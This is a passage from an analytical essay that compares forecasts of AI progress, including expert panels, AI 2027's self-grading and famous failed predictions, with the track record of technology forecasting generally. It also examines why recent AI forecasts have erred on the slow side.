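LEAP began only in 2025, but AI has already passed several of its forecasts for later years. The panel's experts gave even odds that AI would score 55% on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Todd, a panelist, reports that the best FrontierMath score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected faster progress than most panelists, but still forecast only 32% by the end of 2026.

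The panel did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three. With so few problems, one lucky solution adds almost seven percentage points. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set, since the benchmark's problems change over time. By either figure, AI reached the level experts expected for 2030 about five years early.

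In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the longest passed the experts' end-of-year median about two weeks later.

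Panelists also underestimated use of AI, though by less. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

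These comparisons probably make the panel look worse than a full scoring would, because nobody can yet count the forecasts for 2030 that will prove too fast. Todd's review also covers only a handful of questions. Even so, the short-term forecasts for 2025 and 2026, which do not have the first problem, also erred on the slow side.

### The proofs of 2026

The panels' worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

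On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The effort involved as many as 10,000 AI agents, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. The researchers' median forecast, given less than two years earlier, was 28 years too late.

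Other forecasters did better, but not well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Panelists who gave low chances often reasoned that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. As late as June 2026, the median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question had only 17 forecasters. It also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, so it could stay open for years after the problem is solved.

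Few people predicted the breakthrough, but Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

By May 2026 it was easier to see where AI was heading. AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old guess about how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart. A mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". The same writer bet that progress was not about to level off and that AI would soon solve many more problems that nobody could dismiss as easy, and four months later that bet looked very good.

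AI's performance in mathematics still stood out in 2026. That January Ajeya Cotra, who had placed third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, listed ten things AI might do by December, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the year's Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had proved results worthy of a top journal, although people doubted that it could write them up well enough. It had also finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might. But nobody had shown an AI organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was far from being able to organize a wedding.

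Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Most of the surprise was in mathematics. The count alone doesn't make her conclusion obvious, since her probabilities implied that about five of the ten would happen by the end of the year, and by mid-August two clearly had and two more arguably had.

### How *AI 2027* has scored

*AI 2027* is unusual because it makes dozens of dated predictions in a single scenario and its authors have publicly graded them. They express the result as a percentage of the predicted pace. At 65%, an event predicted for 13 months after publication happens after 20 months.

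That was roughly the pace Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 for the predictions about 2025. Results varied widely:

- **Coding benchmark.** The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, several months later than in the scenario.
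- **Time horizons.** Progress matched what the authors' model implied, but it was only two-thirds as fast as a curve they had published by mistake.

Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. Some of the increase came from new data, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been among the slowest. They named public attention to AI as their biggest error in that grading, because the poll they had chosen showed no rise. China had also not merged its AI projects into a national effort, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario.

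Revenue has since risen well above what the scenario projected. Its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual annual rate was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic to calculate that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam, however, found that AI was far behind the scenario in the length of real tasks it can do. Both findings may be correct, because AI can speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks, even if it is unreliable on long ones.

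The authors' medians were later than the scenario's dates, so progress that is slower than the scenario is not necessarily slower than they expected. Even at 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029, before co-author Lifland's original median of 2031 for AGI, an easier milestone. Progress may therefore turn out slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland's median.

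### Predictions that came too early

Forecasts that expected AI too soon go back much further. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, starts with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky later said he was misquoted. In 1988 Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

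Later failed forecasts were more specific. Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car project, said in 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license at 16. By 2020 the company's cars carried passengers without a driver only in parts of Phoenix. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

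That site, also anonymous, grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of eleven, and only one had come true, the gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were Hinton's and three claims by company leaders about 2025. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had talked of AI agents joining the workforce.

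The company leaders missed by much less than Simon or Moravec did. By 2026 Claude was writing that much of Anthropic's code, so Amodei's prediction came true there within about a year of its deadline. As a rule of thumb for the past 18 months, Todd suggests that what a company leader said would happen in six months usually happened in six to 18. Musk's claim is an exception, since AI is still not better than people at everything.

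*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier ones that had already failed. This is the best evidence for the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away, and a good reason to distrust a date given without reasoning.

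But the joke exaggerates how constant the optimism was. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that AI has been hyped repeatedly, so new forecasts are probably too fast as well. He found that the boldest expectations of human-level AI came mainly between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts talked about it as likely to arrive soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling programs that captured specialists' knowledge.

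### Why the two records disagree

The early predictions were mostly about human-level AI decades ahead, and were made when nobody had anything resembling it. The recent panels mostly predicted scores one to five years ahead on tests that AI could already attempt. People forecasting AGI now have working systems and measured trends to start from, which Simon did not, but they still have to guess how far those systems are from doing everything, and how well a panel predicted MATH scores doesn't show whether that guess is right.

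The panels also gave probabilities, which lists of famous predictions usually leave out. The ledger's one success, the Olympiad gold medal, comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk. Yudkowsky had given it at least a 16% chance and Christiano about 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but he never said it would happen. Altman had written that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. Listing both statements as plain predictions overstates Yudkowsky's success and Altman's error.

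Averaging many forecasts removes individual errors, so a panel's median is unlikely to be as wildly early as Minsky's forecast. But it will also probably miss developments that most of the panel finds implausible. A single forecaster occasionally predicts them. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. One success doesn't make bold predictions reliable, since many other people published bold predictions that have been forgotten.

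Forecasts also differ in whether they predict what AI can do or how much people will use it. Hinton's prediction was that AI would read scans better than radiologists, but both websites judge it by how many radiologists have jobs. AI could outperform radiologists at reading scans without reducing their number, because they do other work and cheaper scans can increase demand. Urmson's prediction required a working self-driving car, permission to operate it and a service in his son's city. Forecasts of use that depended on institutions changing have usually been too fast.

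Revenue doesn't fit that pattern. Although it depends on use, both the AI Digest respondents and LEAP's superforecasters either badly underestimated it or expected it to reach a given level months later than it did. Selling subscriptions to programmers and office workers requires no new roads, licenses or hospital procedures, whereas adoption is harder when someone has to hand over responsibility to a machine.

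Much of the difference between the records' success rates comes from what each publisher chose to count. The archive has two categories, "falsified" and "open", and no place for a prediction that came true, so its success rate among settled predictions is zero however well people forecast. The ledger, which picks attention-grabbing predictions but allows successes, has a rate of 20%. The annual State of AI Report grades every prediction it makes for the following year. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. None of the three figures measures how good AI forecasting is in general, since each also depends on how bold the predictions were.

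Lists of surprises have the same fault in reverse. The 2054 forecast for a major mathematical proof is famous because it was so wrong, while the benchmark forecast that was correct to within a point gets little attention. The fairest evidence comes from questions fixed in advance and scored whatever the answer, as in the XPT and the AI Digest survey. Even there, the organizers tend to pick benchmarks that AI is improving on quickly enough to be interesting, and AI companies then work to raise the scores.

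### Whose forecasts have been too slow, and since when

The record of forecasts being too slow seems to begin around 2021. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after ChatGPT's release and found it hard to avoid the verdict "just right". Since Steinhardt's contest in 2021, most panels have underestimated AI's scores.

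The error is largest among people who don't work on AI and smaller among those who follow it closely. In the XPT, superforecasters gave the AI results that occurred less than half the probability that experts did. AI researchers at large expected AI's 2026 results in mathematics decades too late. The AI Digest respondents showed no strong lean toward fast or slow forecasts on benchmarks, and company leaders have predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Superforecasters may be catching up, since in spring 2026 they expected AI to reach eight-hour time horizons two years earlier than LEAP's experts did.

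The evidence that forecasts have been too slow is strongest in mathematics and good for written tests, programming and company revenue. For driverless cars, public concern and the replacement of whole professions, the known errors are mostly in the other direction. If AGI is defined to include physical work or every occupation, its arrival therefore depends partly on things that people have tended to expect too soon.

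The forecasters with the latest AGI dates belong to the groups that most clearly underestimated AI on questions that have since been resolved. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 put HLMI in 2047, and LEAP's experts put AGI in 2050. Their record is a reason to suspect that these dates are too late. It is much weaker evidence that dates between 2027 and 2030 are too late, because most of those come from company leaders and people who follow AI closely, whose errors have been smaller and have gone both ways.

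## Whether technology forecasts in general are too slow

The third step of the argument is that forecasts of technology in general usually prove too slow. Famous anecdotes and the history of solar power support this. But most studies that score large numbers of forecasts have found either no bias in either direction or a tendency to expect too much too soon.

### Experts who doubted what soon happened

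The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected cases of experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962) he blamed two kinds of mistake. One was a "failure of nerve", in which the forecaster has all the necessary facts but won't follow them to their conclusion. In 1926, for example, Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that the most powerful explosive held only about a tenth of the energy needed to lift its own weight clear of the Earth, and concluded that no rocket could reach the Moon. He knew enough physics that he could have worked out that a rocket burns most of its fuel near the Earth, and so doesn't have to carry that fuel to the Moon.

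In a "failure of imagination", the decisive fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't allow for it. One of Clarke's examples is Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, who said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". This was reasonable at the time, because the nuclear reactions physicists could produce used far more energy than they released. Five years later chemists in Berlin split uranium, and in 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. People who expect unforeseen breakthroughs to bring AGI early think today's forecasters are making Rutherford's mistake.

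Even inventors can expect their own work to take longer than it does. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

Such stories show that well-informed people's forecasts can be far too slow, but not how often they are. Clarke was looking for doubters who turned out to be wrong. The engineers who doubted the atomic-powered cars of the 1950s were right, so few people remember them.

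Amara's law holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization in California. If the law is right, forecasts for the next few years should be too fast, and forecasts for several decades ahead too slow. The law is hard to test because it doesn't specify where the short run ends or how to measure an effect, and none of the large studies of past forecasts set out to test it. Where results do separate short horizons from long ones, as with Ray Kurzweil's predictions and with technology costs, they show the opposite pattern.

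### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each prediction on a five-point scale from "bingo" to "what were they thinking?". A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades, both of which required the innovation to have materialized.

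About 45% of the predictions passed. The best-rated included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than 50% in all other fields. Albright attributes this difference to the fact that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

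According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one in favor, a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each of the main hundred more than 83% likely. All the predictions had the same deadline, so where they failed, Kahn and Wiener had expected too much by 2000.

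This kind of scoring can't detect forecasts that were too slow. An innovation that arrived in 1975 counts as a success even if the forecasters privately expected it in 1995, and one they never thought of doesn't count at all. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looked at the same predictions with both errors in mind. He concluded that someone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated the pace of change only in electronics.

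### Forecasts that named a year

A fairer test uses forecasts that give a date, because the event can come earlier or later than predicted. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored such forecasts from government documents and other sources. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013.

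By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did, even though the longer forecasts were allowed more room for error. Forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it.

This is the most direct evidence against a general tendency for forecasts to be too slow. A balance of early and late arrivals may even understate how often forecasts were too fast, because an event that still hasn't happened has no date to compare with the prediction.

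Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, although nothing in the data explained why. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a similar result in a 2012 report that Carie Mullins wrote for the US Defense Department. Mullins was also one of Fye's co-authors, so the two studies aren't independent.

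Older forecasts had mixed results too. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that less than half of Americans' predictions from those years had come true or were coming true. Experts did hardly better than non-experts, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. If forecasters usually underestimated technology, the predictions of change should have done better. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found large misses in both directions in forecasts about manufacturing since 1950. Factories adopted the internet much faster than forecasters expected in the 1990s, but the integration technologies that forecasters had promoted in the 1980s fell short of expectations.

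### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), two senior officials of the US Army's research laboratory, give the most favorable verdict on long-range forecasts. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, at least four scoring each one. A forecast counted as true if any country had a tested and qualified system, sold one commercially or had put one into use, even experimentally. Judges could give partial credit.

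The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as weapons, armor and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The score was only 0.50 for weapons that strike targets in direct view, including lasers and electromagnetic guns.

This result is consistent with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts. If a technology forecast for 2020 arrived in 2005, the forecast passes a test of whether the technology exists by 2020 but fails a test of whether it arrived close to 2020. Kott and Perconti also removed caveats from the original forecasts, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into a statement that the technology would exist.

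Most of the errors were again technologies that had failed to appear, though a few were predictions that something, such as laser weapons, would not be available. Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted. They call this a profound limitation, since for an army an unexpected weapon is as serious as a predicted one that never arrives. So their study suggests that people can often name the technologies of the next 25 years, especially in computing, but it can't show whether forecasters expected too little overall.

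### Science fiction writers and futurists

Two reviews from 2022 seem to disagree about people who write about the distant future. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Holden Karnofsky, covers predictions by Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke. Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the time, chose them because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right. Arb Research searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction and scored the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The table leaves out ambiguous cases.

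| Writer | All predictions: correct | Predictions about technology alone: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |

Karnofsky thought this was respectable for casual guesses, particularly Asimov's, many of which were far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens.

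Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored futurists from a list on Wikipedia and reached a much harsher verdict. Among those who had made enough concrete predictions to score, the best was right 10% of the time. Michio Kaku, a physicist and popular science writer, scored 3%. Luu blamed shallow knowledge of the subjects, too much certainty and a habit of assuming that exponential growth would continue everywhere. People with deep knowledge of a field did better. Steve Yegge, a programmer who made predictions about software in 2004, scored about 50%.

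The reviews differ mainly because they covered different people and graded them differently. Both considered Kurzweil, but Karnofsky relied on earlier projects that had scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, and counted "weakly true" ones as successes. Luu argued that a prediction is either true as written or false, and gave Kurzweil a score of 7% on a different list of his predictions. Luu's standard is better for deciding whether to rely on a stated prediction, though Karnofsky's is reasonable for the looser question of whether people can foresee anything useful about the next few decades.

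These reviews agree more about the direction of the errors: forecasters tended to expect change too soon. Karnofsky called Kurzweil "too aggressive overall", and the science fiction writers' mistakes he lists include hovering ground vehicles and Clarke's 1949 prediction of robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. The futurists Luu reviewed expected ocean colonies before 2000, and Kurzweil expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year every year by 2011. Even the changes Yegge predicted came a little more slowly than he had expected.

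Kurzweil's record also fits poorly with Amara's law. About as many of his 1999 predictions for 2009 proved true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. If people underestimated long-run progress, his twenty-year predictions should have held up better than his ten-year ones, since technology would have had time to catch up.

### Solar power and fusion

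Solar power is the best example of a technology for which forecasts were too slow for years. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared actual costs with 2,905 projections from nine teams of energy modelers. On average, the teams projected that the cost of installing solar power would fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and no projection was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection.

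Modelers call these figures projections, not forecasts, but governments use such models to plan climate policy. The models underestimated how quickly solar power would progress, partly because many included a minimum price for it and limits on how quickly countries could install it. The real price repeatedly fell below those minimums. A 2010 forecast that simply extended the relationship between cost and total production was far more accurate.

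*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues, who found that projections from past cost trends were more accurate than experts' judgments about energy technologies. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 collection of data, notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

The use of a new technology typically follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that standard ways of fitting such a curve to early data put the final level too low, sometimes even after 30% of the growth has happened. Wagenvoort developed a different method using 120 historical technologies. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is higher than nearly all the scenarios in the latest report of the UN's climate panel,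 while its forecast for wind power is lower than many of them. The scenarios may therefore be too slow for solar and too fast for wind.

Fusion power has disappointed forecasters for much longer, and no fusion plant supplies a grid today. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reports that in 1968 the researcher David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, between about 1993 and 2003. In 1980 a US law set the goal of a demonstration plant by the turn of the century, according to Inference.

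In *Fusion power's future*, Peter Turchi (2022) looked back on 60 years in the field and updated the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. In his version, the reactor was expected in 10 years when the research programs were 10 years old, and in 20 years when they were 20 years old. At that rate, each decade of work moves the expected date two decades later. Fusion researchers often reply that the early dates assumed budgets that governments never provided. That may excuse the physicists, but people who relied on the dates were still misled.

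Solar panels were already on sale and getting cheaper when the modelers underestimated them. Fusion had no working power plant, so forecasters had no past costs to extrapolate from and had to guess how many problems remained.

### A forecast with no built-in lean

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how wrong a simple trend forecast should be. They work with the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, y, because a steady percentage fall in cost then becomes a straight line. In their basic model,

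y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. For solar panels it is about −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year. The shock, n(t), is random, with mean zero and variance σ². Shocks don't fade, so a year of unexpectedly high costs raises the starting point for every later year. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

To forecast τ years ahead, the method averages the last m yearly changes and continues at that rate from today's cost. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

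- **Future shocks.** There will be τ of them, each with variance σ², which gives τσ² in total.
- **A wrong estimate of the drift.** The average of m changes has a variance of σ²/m. The forecast repeats this error every year for τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²σ²/m.

Adding the two gives an error variance of σ²(τ + τ²/m). For a forecast ten years ahead from ten years of data, that is σ²(10 + 100/10) = 20σ². Each term contributes half of this, and more data would reduce only the second.

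The standard deviation of the error is the square root of 20σ², or about 4.5σ. For solar panels σ is about 0.15, so the standard deviation is 0.67. The central forecast is that costs fall by 63% in ten years, but the 95% range runs from a fall of 90% to a rise of 37%. Even this range is too narrow, because in real data good years tend to follow good years, which roughly doubles the variance of the errors.

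But in this model, the actual cost is as likely to end up above the forecast as below it, however wide the range. Future shocks are as likely to raise costs as to lower them. The forecast will be too fast if the last ten years were unusually good and too slow if they were unusually bad, and both are equally likely.

Extending a trend also allows for unforeseen breakthroughs, because past breakthroughs helped produce the trend and extending it assumes that new ones will keep coming at about the same rate. Way and colleagues make the related point that the costs of solar power and batteries are predictable even though the particular innovations that lower them are not. Unforeseen breakthroughs therefore make a trend forecast too slow only if they are larger or more frequent than in the past.

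Farmer and Lafond's model assumes that errors in the two directions balance out, which may not be true of real technologies. They tested it by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, using only the data available at each point in the past. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. For horizons of up to 11 years, they found no statistically significant bias toward forecasting progress that was too fast or too slow. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend had implied, which is the opposite of what Amara's law would suggest, although they had much less data for such long horizons.

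Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies may leave out some forecasts that were too fast. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting in the past couldn't have known which technologies would stop improving. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

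Using a different formula would not avoid most surprises. The main alternative, Wright's law, relates cost to the total amount produced instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that forecasts from the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Which technologies, and whose forecasts

Technology forecasts don't seem to be too slow in general. Forecasts of computing have been unusually accurate, and sometimes too slow. Forecasts of solar power were much too slow, but those of fusion, nuclear costs and most of the futurists' grander projects were too optimistic. So were the XPT's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but names computers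 and mobile phones as exceptions that surprised even some of their inventors.

The direction of the error also depends on who is forecasting. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that educated opinion at any given time almost always greatly underestimates what will become possible, while futurists judge what is possible much better but often expect it too soon. This impression comes from reading old predictions, not counting them, but it fits the evidence. Clarke's stories are mostly about respected people who called something impossible, whereas the studies mostly scored people who predicted that something would be done.

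AI resembles computing in some ways, since it runs on chips and has measurable trends behind it. This is a reason to expect forecasts of its near-term progress to be more accurate than forecasts of new weapons or power plants. But AGI is more like fusion power, because nobody has yet built an AGI or a fusion power plant. The history of other technologies therefore gives good reason to expect AGI forecasts to be off by years, but little reason to expect AGI to arrive earlier than forecast.

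## Why forecasts are too slow, and whether to move the dates earlier

Technology forecasts in general don't tend to be too slow, but most panels that have forecast AI since 2021 have underestimated its progress. If we knew why, we could correct today's AGI dates for the same mistake. The proposed causes range from poor intuition about growth to breakthroughs that no forecaster could have named in advance. Each has some evidence for it, but the evidence rarely shows how many years a forecast is off.

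### Poor intuition for exponential growth

Many measures of AI grow exponentially, which means they multiply by the same factor in each period. People tend to underestimate this kind of growth. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people rising series of numbers and asked them to continue each series by intuition. According to a 1977 follow-up, Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, most people answered as if the exponent were about a fifth of its true size, or a twenty-fifth if they saw a graph instead of numbers.

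One of the series in the follow-up shows how large the error can be. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. If the trend continues, it reaches 22,026 in 1980. Someone who uses only a fifth of the exponent multiplies by about 1.2 each year instead of 2.7 and arrives at roughly 400. (The psychologists' model has another term, which varied a good deal between people, so real guesses were more spread out than this.)

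People also make this mistake when money is at stake. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households more prone to it borrow more and save less, even after accounting for many other differences between them.

People's estimates of exponential growth depend a good deal on how the growth is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how far a disease would spread. When told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000 cases. The right answer was about a million. Other participants were told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same speed. Of these, 67% guessed too low, and the median guess was 256,000. For a slower disease that doubled every eight days, the median guess was slightly too high.

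These experiments measured quick intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar's participants had 30 seconds for each problem and were told not to use formulas, whereas a forecaster can use a calculator and take as long as she likes. METR also publishes its trend as a doubling time, which people handle better. The size of the mistake also varies from person to person. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* estimates that about a third of a representative sample of Americans ignore compounding completely.

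Results from the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, also count against this explanation. Its forecasters underestimated AI progress but greatly overestimated carbon capture, which they would not have done if they underestimated all exponential growth. Poor intuition about growth probably explains some of the public's late dates for AI milestones, but it explains less about the dates experienced forecasters give.

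### Reading scores on a straight scale

A benchmark score can't pass 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long and usually follows an S-curve. Progress that looks uneven on such a curve may be steady when measured by the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

Suppose an AI scores 2% on a test and improves steadily, with its odds doubling every six months. Over three years, its scores are about 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. A forecaster who sees the first two scores and adds two points every six months will predict a final score of 14% instead of 57%. Todd made this kind of mistake in early 2025. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

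The same habit makes forecasts too fast higher up the curve. Someone who sees the score go from 40% to 57% and adds 17 points twice more will predict 91% a year later, but if the odds double each time, the score will reach only 84%. The AI Digest forecasts for 2025 fit this pattern loosely. Respondents underestimated progress on two tests where AI began at 25% and 35%, and overestimated it on a test where AI began at 72%. They were almost exactly right on two other tests, and five tests are too few to confirm the pattern.

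The best-known failure had a different cause. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's forecasters predicted scores on the MATH benchmark that correspond to the odds of a correct answer nearly doubling every year. That was the right kind of curve, but the rate was much too slow.

### Expecting the old pace to return

Todd says his forecasts were also too slow because they often fell halfway between an old trend and a new one. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and although it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, it did. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this error and his reading of benchmark scores, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

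LEAP's experts seem to have done the same thing a year later. Their spring 2026 forecast for METR's 80% time horizon implied 1.2 doublings in about eight months, or one every seven months. That was the old pace rather than the more recent doubling every four months, though the experts may have reached their figure in some other way.

Expecting a fast trend to slow down is often sensible. A good year may be partly due to luck or to a gain that can't be repeated, and OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining may turn out to be catching up after two slow years. Forecasters who assumed that every burst of progress would continue would often predict faster progress than occurred. But in 2025 and 2026, forecasters erred by still giving the old rate so much weight after more than a year of evidence for the new one.

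Even specialists can struggle to explain why their forecasts were too slow. After METR's report on Anthropic surprised Lifland and colleagues in November, they compared several explanations for their model's error, including wrong inputs and missing parts of the model, but reached no strong conclusion.

### Multiplying many necessary steps

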